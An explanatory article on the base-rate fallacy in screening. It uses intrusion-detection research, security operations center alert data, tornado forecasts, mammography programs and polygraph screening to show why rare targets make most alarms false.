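# The base-rate fallacy in screening many benign agents for a few hostile ones

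## How an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something rare is from the reliability of a sign of it alone, without considering how rare it is. The sign might be a positive test for a disease or an alarm on a computer network. Psychologists have studied the error in experiments since the early 1970s. It causes trouble wherever there are a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones, as is normal in medical screening and computer security. An AI system that deals with strangers may face the same situation.

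The standard illustration of the base-rate fallacy in computer security comes from medicine. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a patient who has tested positive for a disease. The test is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and negative for 99% of people who don't, but only 1 person in 10,000 has it. What is the chance that this patient has the disease?

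Something near 99% is the tempting answer. The right answer is about 1%, and Axelsson admits that it came as a surprise.

Suppose a million people take the test. If 1 in 10,000 has the disease, 100 of them are ill, and the test correctly flags 99. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 people. So 10,098 people test positive, but only 99 of them are ill. The test has the same 1% error rate in both groups, but most positives are false because the healthy group is about 10,000 times larger.

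A positive result still raises the patient's risk 98-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.98%. A negative result is close to conclusive, because only one of the 989,902 people who get one is ill. The calculation assumes that the million people were not selected for testing because of their risk. If a doctor ordered the test because of symptoms, the relevant base rate is the disease's prevalence among people with those symptoms, which could be far above 1 in 10,000.

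### The same numbers for an agent among strangers

In the next example, an agent takes the doctor's place. An agent is any party that acts and can itself be screened, whether a program, an AI system or a person. This one meets a million other agents, its counterparts, and must judge each before dealing with it. A hundred of the counterparts are hostile, meaning that they intend harm or have been taken over by someone who does. The rest are benign, including those that are clumsy or merely strange. A detector examines each counterpart once and either raises an alarm or stays silent, with the same error rates as the medical test.

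| | Hostile | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of screened cases that are truly hostile. From the bottom row, it is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

Reading down the columns gives the detector's two rates. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of hostile cases that set off the alarm, here 99 of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that set it off, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%.

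Precision is the share of alarms that are true. In the top row, that is 99 of 10,098, or 0.98%. Doctors call it the positive predictive value, and Axelsson calls it the "Bayesian detection rate". An agent that has just received an alarm about a counterpart needs this figure, but can't get it from the detector's specifications alone because it also depends on what share of the screened agents are hostile.

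Some writers use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, which in this table is 99%, rather than the share of benign agents that are flagged, which is 1%. *False alarms and close calls*, for example, gives the national false alarm rate for American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four were not followed by a tornado. Axelsson's article defines the rate as a share of benign events, but then refers to a "50% false alarm rate" where the context requires it to mean that half the alarms are false. Under the article's own definition, a 50% rate would mean that the detector flags half of all benign events.

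### Bayes' rule, twice

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that does this sum without a table. Written for precision, it is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are hostile and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged, so it covers every alarm. With the numbers of the example:

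$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.000099}{0.010098} \approx 0.0098$$

The effect also appears with less extreme rarity. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do 89 of the 990 healthy women, so precision is about 9%.

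The second form of the rule works with odds, and it is easier to carry in the head. Odds compare the hostile with the benign directly: 100 hostile counterparts against 999,900 benign ones is 1 to 9,999. An alarm acts on the two groups like a pair of sieves. It retains 99% of the hostile and 1% of the benign, so among the flagged counterparts the ratio of hostile to benign is 99 times what it was. That factor is the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, states the rule this way:

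$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before the alarm} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

For the screening agent, multiplying odds of 1 to 9,999 by 99 gives 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. That is one hostile counterpart for every 101 benign ones, or 1 in 102, which is the same 0.98%.

Bar-Hillel's own example has less extreme numbers. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab causes an accident at night and drives off. A witness says it was Green, and in tests the witness identifies either color correctly 80% of the time. The odds of Green before the testimony are 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the two gives odds of 60 to 85, so the chance that the cab was Green is 41%, and it is still more likely to have been Blue.

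The odds form separates what belongs to the detector from what belongs to the population. As long as the hostile and the benign remain the same kinds of case, the likelihood ratio stays at 99 wherever the detector goes, and only the odds before the alarm change. This is what happens to one and the same detector as hostile counterparts become rarer:

| Base rate | Odds before the alarm | Odds after the alarm | Precision |
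|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 101 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | about 1 to 1,010 | 0.1% |

The third row is the turning point, because an alarm makes a counterpart more likely hostile than benign only when the likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against hostility. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example almost exactly at this point. With one attack for every 100 benign cases, a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. If 1 counterpart in 10,000 is hostile, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 for an alarm to be right half the time. A detector that catches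 99% of hostile counterparts can reach that ratio only if it flags no more than about 1 in 10,100 benign ones.

### The arithmetic and the fallacy

Any detector with a false-alarm rate above zero has low precision when the base rate is low enough. This follows from arithmetic, and no amount of statistical training changes it. The base-rate fallacy is a mistake in interpreting the alarm, made by a person or program that fails to allow for the base rate. Two people can receive the same alarm from the same detector and reach different conclusions. One commits the fallacy by concluding that the counterpart is 99% likely to be hostile, while the other allows for the base rate and correctly concludes that it is 1% likely.

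In the security literature, "base-rate fallacy" can mean either the arithmetic that makes most alarms false when attacks are rare or the human error of ignoring that arithmetic. Axelsson uses it in the first sense in the abstract, which says the fallacy is why a useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. The body of the article applies it to people, who "do not take the basic rate of incidence" into account. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, says that most intrusion detection systems "suffer from" the fallacy. Those systems have low precision, and whether that misleads anyone depends on the person reading the alarms.

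Bar-Hillel keeps to the psychological meaning of the fallacy, which is a failure to consider relevant background information. By that definition, a person who answers 80% to the cab problem commits it. That answer would be correct in a city with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, just as 99% would be correct for the screening agent if half of all counterparts were hostile. Anyone who takes the detector's accuracy as the probability of hostility assumes, usually without noticing, that hostile and benign agents are equally common.

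Even people who know the formulas can miss the assumption. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, an article on how doctors should read test results, derives the likelihood ratio correctly and gives the formula that combines it with prevalence, but also states that a likelihood ratio above 1 makes the disease "more than chance (head or tail)". Taken literally, this is the base-rate fallacy: the medical test in Axelsson's example has a likelihood ratio of 99, yet a patient who tests positive is still about 99% likely to be healthy.

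How often people ignore base rates is disputed, and *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (2010) argues that psychologists have oversold the idea. That dispute is about how people judge probabilities, so it doesn't change the numbers in the table of a million counterparts.

The fallacy and low precision need different remedies. Better reasoning corrects the fallacy but leaves precision at 1%. Raising precision requires changing the detector or who gets screened. A judge who has learned to distrust alarms can also distrust them too much. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a company that screens its computer users for a few hackers, and describes how acting on every alarm is expensive, because so many are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. In the million-counterpart example, the flagged group is about 1% of the population and contains 99 of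 the 100 hostile counterparts. Nobody should treat each of its members as hostile, but it is a much better place to look than the whole population.

### What "99% accurate" leaves open

Axelsson got the idea for the medical example from an exercise in Chapter 13 of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig explain in brackets that "99% accurate" means a 99% chance of testing positive for someone who has the disease and a 99% chance of testing negative for someone who doesn't. Without this definition, the exercise would have no definite answer.

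On its own, the phrase could also reasonably mean that 99% of alarms are true, in which case the patient has good reason to worry, or it could refer only to the detection rate. The Texas slides use "accurate" in nearly this second sense, for a detector that catches every genuine attack, and "precise" for one that never flags legitimate behavior. Neither is the word's usual statistical meaning. In statistics, accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts, including both alarms and silences, that are right.

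That last measure, overall accuracy, is the misleading one when hostility is rare. The detector in the table is right about 99 hostile and 989,901 benign counterparts out of a million, so it is 99% accurate. A second detector that misses all 100 hostile counterparts and flags 9,900 benign ones is also 99% accurate, though every alarm it raises is false. A third detector that never raises an alarm is wrong only about the 100 hostile counterparts, which makes it 99.99% accurate. It makes one hundredth as many mistakes as the detector in the table, even though it finds none of the hostile counterparts and the detector in the table finds 99 of them.

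In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the United States and reported that more than 95% were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Over three months, he made 2,803 forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes came without a warning, and 2,680 forecasts of no tornado were correct, so his overall accuracy was 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

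Finley's forecasts still had some value. Gilbert calculated that 100 tornado warnings issued at random would include about 2 hits, compared with Finley's 28. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score equal to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 0.52, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero.

Finley's table has been a teaching example ever since, but even people who teach with it can misread it. The top row shows that the odds of a tornado forecast being a hit were 28 to 72. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research center, gives those odds as roughly 45 to 1. It mistakenly uses the odds ratio, which is about 45 and is the odds of a tornado after a "tornado" forecast divided by the odds after a "no tornado" forecast.

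## Why the false-alarm rate limits intrusion detection

Axelsson used the disease test to introduce his main subject, intrusion detection systems. These programs read records of activity on a computer network and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. Some search for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks. Others use anomaly detection, which means they learn what is normal for a user or machine and flag whatever departs from it.

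Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system more than its ability to recognize attacks does. He repeated the argument in a 2000 journal article and added a comparison with the detectors of the time.

### A small site with two attacks a day

Good figures for the base rate of intrusions were hard to find, so Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With detailed logging switched on, its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site has one or two attempted intrusions a day. Axelsson had earlier studied the traces that attacks leave in the logs of SunOS, a version of Unix, and estimated from them that an average intrusion affects ten records. A single security officer, who probably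 has other duties, answers the alarms.

With two intrusions a day, 20 of the 1,000,000 records belong to an attack, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Axelsson calls a block of ten records an event, so the site produces 100,000 events a day, and 2 of them are intrusions.

Suppose the detector catches every attack and flags only 1 in 100,000 benign events. The 99,998 benign events produce one false alarm a day on average, and the two intrusions produce two true ones. Precision is therefore two in three, which Axelsson gives as 66%.

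Axelsson considers a detection rate of 70% more realistic. The officer then gets an average of 1.4 true alarms and 1 false alarm a day, and precision falls to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then has a precision of only 2 in 102, or about 2%, although its false-alarm rate is a tenth of the disease test's.

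The same sum for other combinations gives this table:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision, 100% detection | Precision, 70% detection | Precision, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 67% |

Axelsson advises comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch. Here the comparison is between 100 false alarms a day and two intrusions at most, though a manager might think 100 false alarms tolerable for a site with 100,000 events.

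### How low the false-alarm rate must be

The odds form of Bayes' rule turns this into a general requirement. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *q* for the precision someone wants. The base-rate odds are then *b*/(1 − *b*), the likelihood ratio is *d*/*f*, and a precision of *q* is the same thing as odds of *q* to 1 − *q*. So the detector is good enough if

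$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{f} \geq \frac{q}{1-q}$$

and solving for *f* gives the highest false-alarm rate it can afford:

$$f \leq \frac{b}{1-b} \times d \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the detection rate is 90%, there are on average 0.9 true alarms for every 999 benign cases. A precision of 50% means one false alarm per true alarm, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.9/999, which is 0.09%, or 1 in 1,110. A precision of 90% means one false alarm per nine true alarms, which lowers the limit to 0.01%, or 1 in 9,990.

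Counting cases gives the same answer. Among a million counterparts, 1,000 are hostile and the detector flags 900 of them. For half of all alarms to be true, it can flag at most 900 of the 999,000 benign counterparts, and for nine in ten to be true, at most 100.

The base rate at Axelsson's site is 50 times lower. For half its alarms to be true, a detector that catches 70% of attacks there can flag at most 1 in about 71,000 benign events. For 90% of its alarms to be true, it can flag at most 1 in about 643,000, or one false alarm about every six days.

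The formula also shows why better detection does little for precision, though catching more attacks is very valuable in itself. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so a designer who starts at 70% can raise it by a factor of at most 1.43. The false-alarm rate has no such limit on improvement and can differ between two detectors by a factor of a thousand. In the table, raising detection from 70% to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 lifts precision from 58% to 67%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms lifts it to 93%. A detector that misses nine attacks in ten is as precise as one that catches every attack but has ten times the false-alarm rate.

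### What silence is worth

The absence of an alarm is far more reliable than an alarm, mainly because almost all events are benign. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. With 70% detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an event that raises no alarm has a 99.9994% probability of being benign, but an event chosen at random already has a 99.998% probability. The detector does reduce the risk that an unflagged event is hostile, from 20 in a million to 6 in a million, but that risk was already tiny.

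The absence of an alarm is reassuring about a single event, but not about a whole day. If two attacks come every day, the detector has missed both on any day without an alarm. If it has a 70% chance of catching each attack, independently of the other, it misses both about one day in eleven.

### The unit of analysis

A false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the number of benign cases in a day depends on how much activity counts as one case. Axelsson treated ten audit records as one case and admitted that he had skirted the issue of how to define one.

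The next table is based on the same site, the same two attacks and a detection rate of 70%, with the requirement that half of all alarms be true. It assumes that there are 24 users and that the two attacks fall in different units.

| One case is | Cases a day | Hostile cases | Highest affordable false-alarm rate | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an event of 10 records | 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 |
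| a session of 1,000 records | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 713 | 1.4 |
| one user's whole day | 24 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 1.4 |

The tolerable false-alarm rate varies more than four-thousandfold depending on how the log is divided, but the tolerable number of false alarms does not change. An officer who gets 1.4 true alarms a day and wants half of all alarms to be true can tolerate 1.4 false ones a day. A detector advertised with a "1% false-alarm rate" would produce 1,000 false alarms a day if it classified events, ten if it classified sessions, and one every four or five days if it classified whole days.

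Larger units don't solve the problem by themselves, because the detector must still achieve a low false-alarm rate on them. If its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000 per event and it flags a session whenever any of the session's 100 events triggers an alarm, it flags almost 10% of benign sessions. A verdict on a user's whole day also arrives only after the day is over, and the attacker may have finished by then.

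Counting alarms can also make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose a detector judges each record separately, catches every hostile one and flags 1 benign record in 100,000. It raises 20 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, so its precision is 67%. But the 20 true alarms come from only two attacks. If the 10 false alarms are unrelated, the officer has 12 leads to follow, and 10 of them are false.

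Some attacks have no typical size. Axelsson concedes that a masquerader, someone using a stolen account, could affect far more than the scenario's ten records. The scenario therefore suits short, immediate attacks better than it suits the long impersonations that anomaly detection is meant to find.

### The detectors of the 1990s

Axelsson set the requirement at 70% detection with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and compared three sets of published results against it. Lincoln Labs tested signature detectors for DARPA, the US defense research agency, on a simulated network with traffic modeled on a large Air Force base and a research institute. Warrender and colleagues tested several methods on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, mostly from machines in real use. Helman and Liepins tested two statistical anomaly detectors in 1993.

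The detectors of Helman and Liepins had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, as did two of the DARPA entrants. The best DARPA entrant came close to meeting the requirement, as did two of the methods that Warrender and colleagues tried, a rule learner called RIPPER and a hidden Markov model. Several other detectors exceeded the false-alarm limit by a factor of ten to a thousand, and some of those still detected less than 70% of intrusions. Axelsson put the resulting precision between 0.15% and 15%.

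These figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. Axelsson used the best value wherever a study gave a range. He also suspected that the DARPA tests had used much the same background traffic for training and evaluation, which would mean the detectors were never tested on new kinds of harmless activity. He could not check this because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data.

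In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even signature detection could meet the standard. His 2000 article is milder, and concludes that anomaly detection has a long way to go while the picture for signature detection is "less clear." This contrast is slightly overstated, because RIPPER and the hidden Markov model were among the best performers, and both learned what normal sequences of system calls look like, which is close to Axelsson's own definition of anomaly detection.

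### How much rests on assumptions

Axelsson calls the probabilities in the scenario subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. An error in the assumed attack rate changes the acceptable false-alarm rate in proportion. If there were 20 attacks a day instead of 2, a detector could raise about ten times as many false alarms and still meet the requirement. That would be enough for detectors that were ten times too noisy, but not for noisier ones.

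The scenario also has only one kind of intrusion. Real attacks differ in how common they are and how easy they are to detect, so a single detection rate may not show that a detector catches every password-guessing attempt but no stolen accounts.

The weakest assumption is about how the officer responds to false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the perfect detector raises twelve alarms a day. At five minutes each, the officer can check them all in an hour and find both attacks. The workload is manageable, but Axelsson rejects this detector because he thinks an officer who finds ten out of twelve alarms false will soon stop checking. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that people lose trust in an alarm even before half of its alerts are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact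 of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports one of the experiments since run with security alerts. The requirement of 1 in 100,000 therefore depends partly on how people respond to false alarms, though the formula for the maximum acceptable rate does not.

### Two decades later

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more audit records, while attacks probably wouldn't increase as fast. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, returned to the question in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). By then, machine learning had become the popular way to build detectors that don't depend on signatures. Most published detectors of this kind still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and a rare few got as low as 1 in 1,000.

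Erbacher illustrated the effect of such rates using a university campus's inbound traffic in 2011, which was 2.5 terabytes a day. At about 871 bytes a packet, that is roughly 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which is good by the standards of the literature, raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need some 37,000 analysts.

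No one would run a security team that way. The result is absurd partly because Erbacher sends every flagged packet to a human as a separate alarm, while granting that the problem is smaller for sessions. It is still fair to apply the calculation to papers that report their error rates per packet. One analyst could keep up with that campus only if the detector flagged no more than about 1 packet in 10 million.

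Erbacher also found papers that define the false-alarm rate as the share of attacks that the detector misses, which involves no alarms at all.

### Alerts in security operations centers

Large organizations now send their alerts to a security operations center, a team of analysts who decide which ones to investigate. The analysts see the alerts but seldom count the benign events that didn't trigger one. Field data can therefore give a detector's precision, but usually not its false-alarm rate.

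Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, found no standard benchmark for daily alert volume, with reports ranging from a few hundred to more than ten thousand. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organizations nearly half go uninvestigated. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), false positives remained the leading operational burden. Such surveys rely on reports from security staff, which are weaker evidence than counts from logs.

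*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) reports alert and incident counts from a commercial security operations center. Over 390 days, network sensors at two of the center's largest customers, an educational institution and an IT company, raised about 30 million alerts, or about 77,000 a day. In the same period, the center reported 42 incidents, about one every nine days.

That is roughly 700,000 alerts for each incident. The share of alerts that were true could be higher than one in 700,000, because one incident can set off many alerts and this center counts an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. The total also includes alerts from rules that the center had already switched off for being too noisy. Most of the noise came from a small minority of rules, while about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day. One noisy rule flagged attempts to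 reach the administrator page of the web program ColdFusion, and most of its false alarms were for machines that didn't run ColdFusion.

How many alerts are false depends heavily on what "false" means. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the center that protects a US supercomputing facility, where 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts arrived each day between 2018 and 2022. For the last 20 months of that period they sorted the alerts by cause:

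| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule correctly | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The third group includes 2.7 million alerts that outside security firms set off while testing the network with permission. The detector worked as intended, but there was nothing to respond to. At least 27% of the alerts were true if failed attacks count as hostile, but the known share drops to about 1 in 13,000 if only successful attacks count.

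Axelsson assumed one or two attempted attacks a day in his scenario. The supercomputing center, a much larger site open to users all over the world, logged more than 6,000 alerts a day from failed attacks, nearly all of them automated scans. Attempts have increased far more than Axelsson expected, but successful attacks, which an analyst most needs to find, have stayed rare.

The 1,114 true alerts came from only three attacks, and a single compromised database server accounts for 1,101 of them. Over the full four years, Yang and colleagues traced 11 successful attacks. Four of these raised no relevant network alert, and users or other monitoring tools discovered them instead. Despite its enormous number of alarms, the center could not treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

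Measurements from 2026 are consistent with this, though none gives a reliable figure for the share of false alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts from one security tool on 44 servers in a company's production network in less than six days. An attack staged by the researchers caused 1,866 of these alerts, so the 12% share of true alerts is an artifact of the experiment. The other alerts, about 2,300 a day, were false. In a separate test network with a staged attack lasting eight days, only 2 of about 130,000 network alerts came from the attack. The researchers left the network alerts out of their evaluation because two true cases are too few for stable statistics.

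Filtering reduces the number of alerts but still leaves a lot of work. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two different accounts of the daily alert volume at an internet company with billions of users. In one, tens of thousands of raw alerts are filtered to thousands that people must examine; in the other, thousands are filtered to hundreds. An analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each serious alert, so even 300 a day would take 50 to 100 hours of work.

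Precision can be much higher when the detector's target is less rare. *ADR* (2026) describes a company that screened the sessions of its own AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of the flagged sessions to be true positives, 17% to be true but not malicious, and 49% to be false. Exposed passwords and other credentials, a fairly common problem at the company, were the most frequent true cases. Two automatic stages had filtered the sessions before the analysts judged them.

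### What it costs to cut false alarms

When a rule raises too many false alarms, security teams narrow it. Teuwen and Zambon found that rules written to match a general feature of malicious behavior, in the hope of catching more variants, made significantly more work for analysts. But narrowing rules or retiring old ones can also cause teams to miss incidents. Ten of the 42 incidents at their center came to light only through rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

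Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked this narrowing over nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers usually fix a rule that raises too many false alarms by adding an exclusion, a line that makes the rule ignore, for example, a backup program that reads the disk directly. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force three years after being added.

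Each exclusion lowers the false-alarm rate and usually raises precision. Precision doesn't account for attacks that an exclusion lets through, because they raise no alarm. Among the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location, 64% would also cover a program run by an attacker with no special privileges, who only has to choose the right file name.

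## What medical and security screening show

Health services use mammograms to screen healthy women for breast cancer, and the US government has used polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen its employees for spies. Both tests are used to find something rare, and most of their alarms are false. Mammography has still become routine, while a scientific panel concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The reasons for this difference also matter to an agent that has to screen strangers.

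### From mammogram to diagnosis

In 2023 Germany offered women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every two years. Two doctors read each woman's images independently. If either saw something suspicious, both discussed the case with the doctor in charge, who decided whether to call the woman back for more tests, the program's equivalent of an alarm.

The program's annual report, Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie's *Jahresbericht Evaluation 2023* (2025), gives the number of women at each stage. Dividing the number of cancers by these figures shows how the odds change along the way:

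| Stage | Women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Had a mammogram | 3,121,605 | 0.6% |
| Recalled | 125,892 | 15% |
| Came for further tests | 123,694 | 16% |
| Needed a biopsy | 35,081 | 55% |
| Had cancer | 19,439 | 100% |

About 15% of the women recalled had cancer, so there were five or six false alarms for every correct recall. The doctors recalled about 3.4% of the women who did not have cancer, compared with 9% in the textbook example from Feufel and colleagues.

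Physical examination, ultrasound and more X-rays cleared 72% of the women who came back. The rest needed a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. About 15,600 women without cancer, or 1 in 200 of those screened, had a biopsy.

Wales, which screens women every three years, has similar results. Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) records 133,339 women screened, 4,816 recalled, 2,351 given needle biopsies and 1,303 cancers found. Precision was 27%, well above Germany's. Welsh doctors recalled a slightly smaller share of women and found cancer in 9.8 of every 1,000 screened, compared with 6.2 in Germany.

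These figures count every confirmed cancer as a success, which is too generous. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in England in 2024/25, but acknowledges that some women receive treatment for slow-growing cancers that might never have harmed them. In Germany, about a fifth of the cancers found had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. A biopsy can confirm that the alarm was correct in these cases, but doctors can't tell which of the cancers will eventually grow into that tissue, and they usually recommend treatment.

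The case for mammography therefore depends on the deaths it prevents rather than on its precision. Randomized trials in the 1970s and 1980s found that inviting women to screening lowered their risk of dying from breast cancer by 20–25%. A German evaluation covering 2007 to 2019 found that deaths from breast cancer were 20–30% lower among women who attended than among those who didn't. Women who choose to attend may differ from those who stay away, so the trials are the stronger evidence. Germany's official guide for patients estimates that if 1,000 women attend regularly for 25 years, screening saves 3 to 8 of them from dying of breast cancer.

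### How age and earlier visits change precision

The German figures also show how much precision depends on who comes to be screened. In this table, precision is the cancer rate divided by the recall rate:

| Women screened in 2023 | Recalled | Cancers per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, all ages | 10.8% | 8.7 | 8% |
| First visit, age 50–54 | 10.9% | 7.6 | 7% |
| First visit, age 65–69 | 10.1% | 17.1 | 17% |
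| Later visit, all ages | 2.8% | 5.8 | 21% |
| Later visit, age 50–54 | 3.2% | 4.0 | 13% |
| Later visit, age 65–69 | 2.8% | 7.7 | 28% |

Doctors recall about one in ten women after a first screening visit, and this rate barely changes with age. But cancer is more than twice as common in the oldest group as in the youngest. This higher base rate makes a recall more than twice as likely to be right in the oldest group.

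Precision rises from 8% at first visits to 21% at later ones, even though cancer is a third rarer at later visits, which on its own would lower precision. It rises because doctors recall only about 2% of healthy women at later visits, compared with 10% at first visits.

Public Health Wales explains that at a first visit there are no earlier images for comparison. A harmless lump that looks suspicious on its own is much less worrying if it looked the same three years ago. The benefit seems to come mostly from having this record of the same person. The German report adds that first-time visitors are mostly in their early fifties, when denser breast tissue can make images harder to read, but this can't be the main reason because the recall rate for women aged 65–69 is also higher at a first visit (10.1%) than at later ones (2.8%).

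In the Welsh program, precision was 16% for women answering their first invitation, 30% for those who had attended within the past five years, and 37% for those who had asked to come or whose family doctor had sent them. Cancer was about twice as common in this last group as in the program overall, presumably because age or a symptom had given many of them a reason to come.

A program can also raise precision by recalling fewer people. Wales cut its recall rate from 4.8% in 2021-22 to 3.6% two years later, and precision rose from 22% to 27%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women also fell, from 10.4 to 9.8. The doctors may have become better at dismissing harmless images, or they may have missed more cancers. There may also have been fewer cancers to find, since the pandemic had lengthened the wait between screenings. The annual figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

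### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other physical signs while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen government employees, including those at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

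The council's expert committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. Machine-learning researchers call this measure AUROC, and it does not depend on how common spies are. An agency using the test still has to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. The committee worked out the results for a sensitive threshold and a strict one, and the last three rows of the table follow from its counts:

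| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |

At the sensitive threshold, the agency catches most of the spies but also suspects about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. If it uses the strict threshold instead, it suspects few loyal employees but misses most of the spies. The strict test gives the right verdict on more than 99.5% of employees, but clearing every employee would be right even more often.

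Passing the strict test is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. Yet the committee found that officials in several agencies commonly believed that passing "cleared" an employee of suspicion.

The same polygraph test looks much better in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. Someone who has seen the test work on suspects could easily overestimate how well it screens employees.

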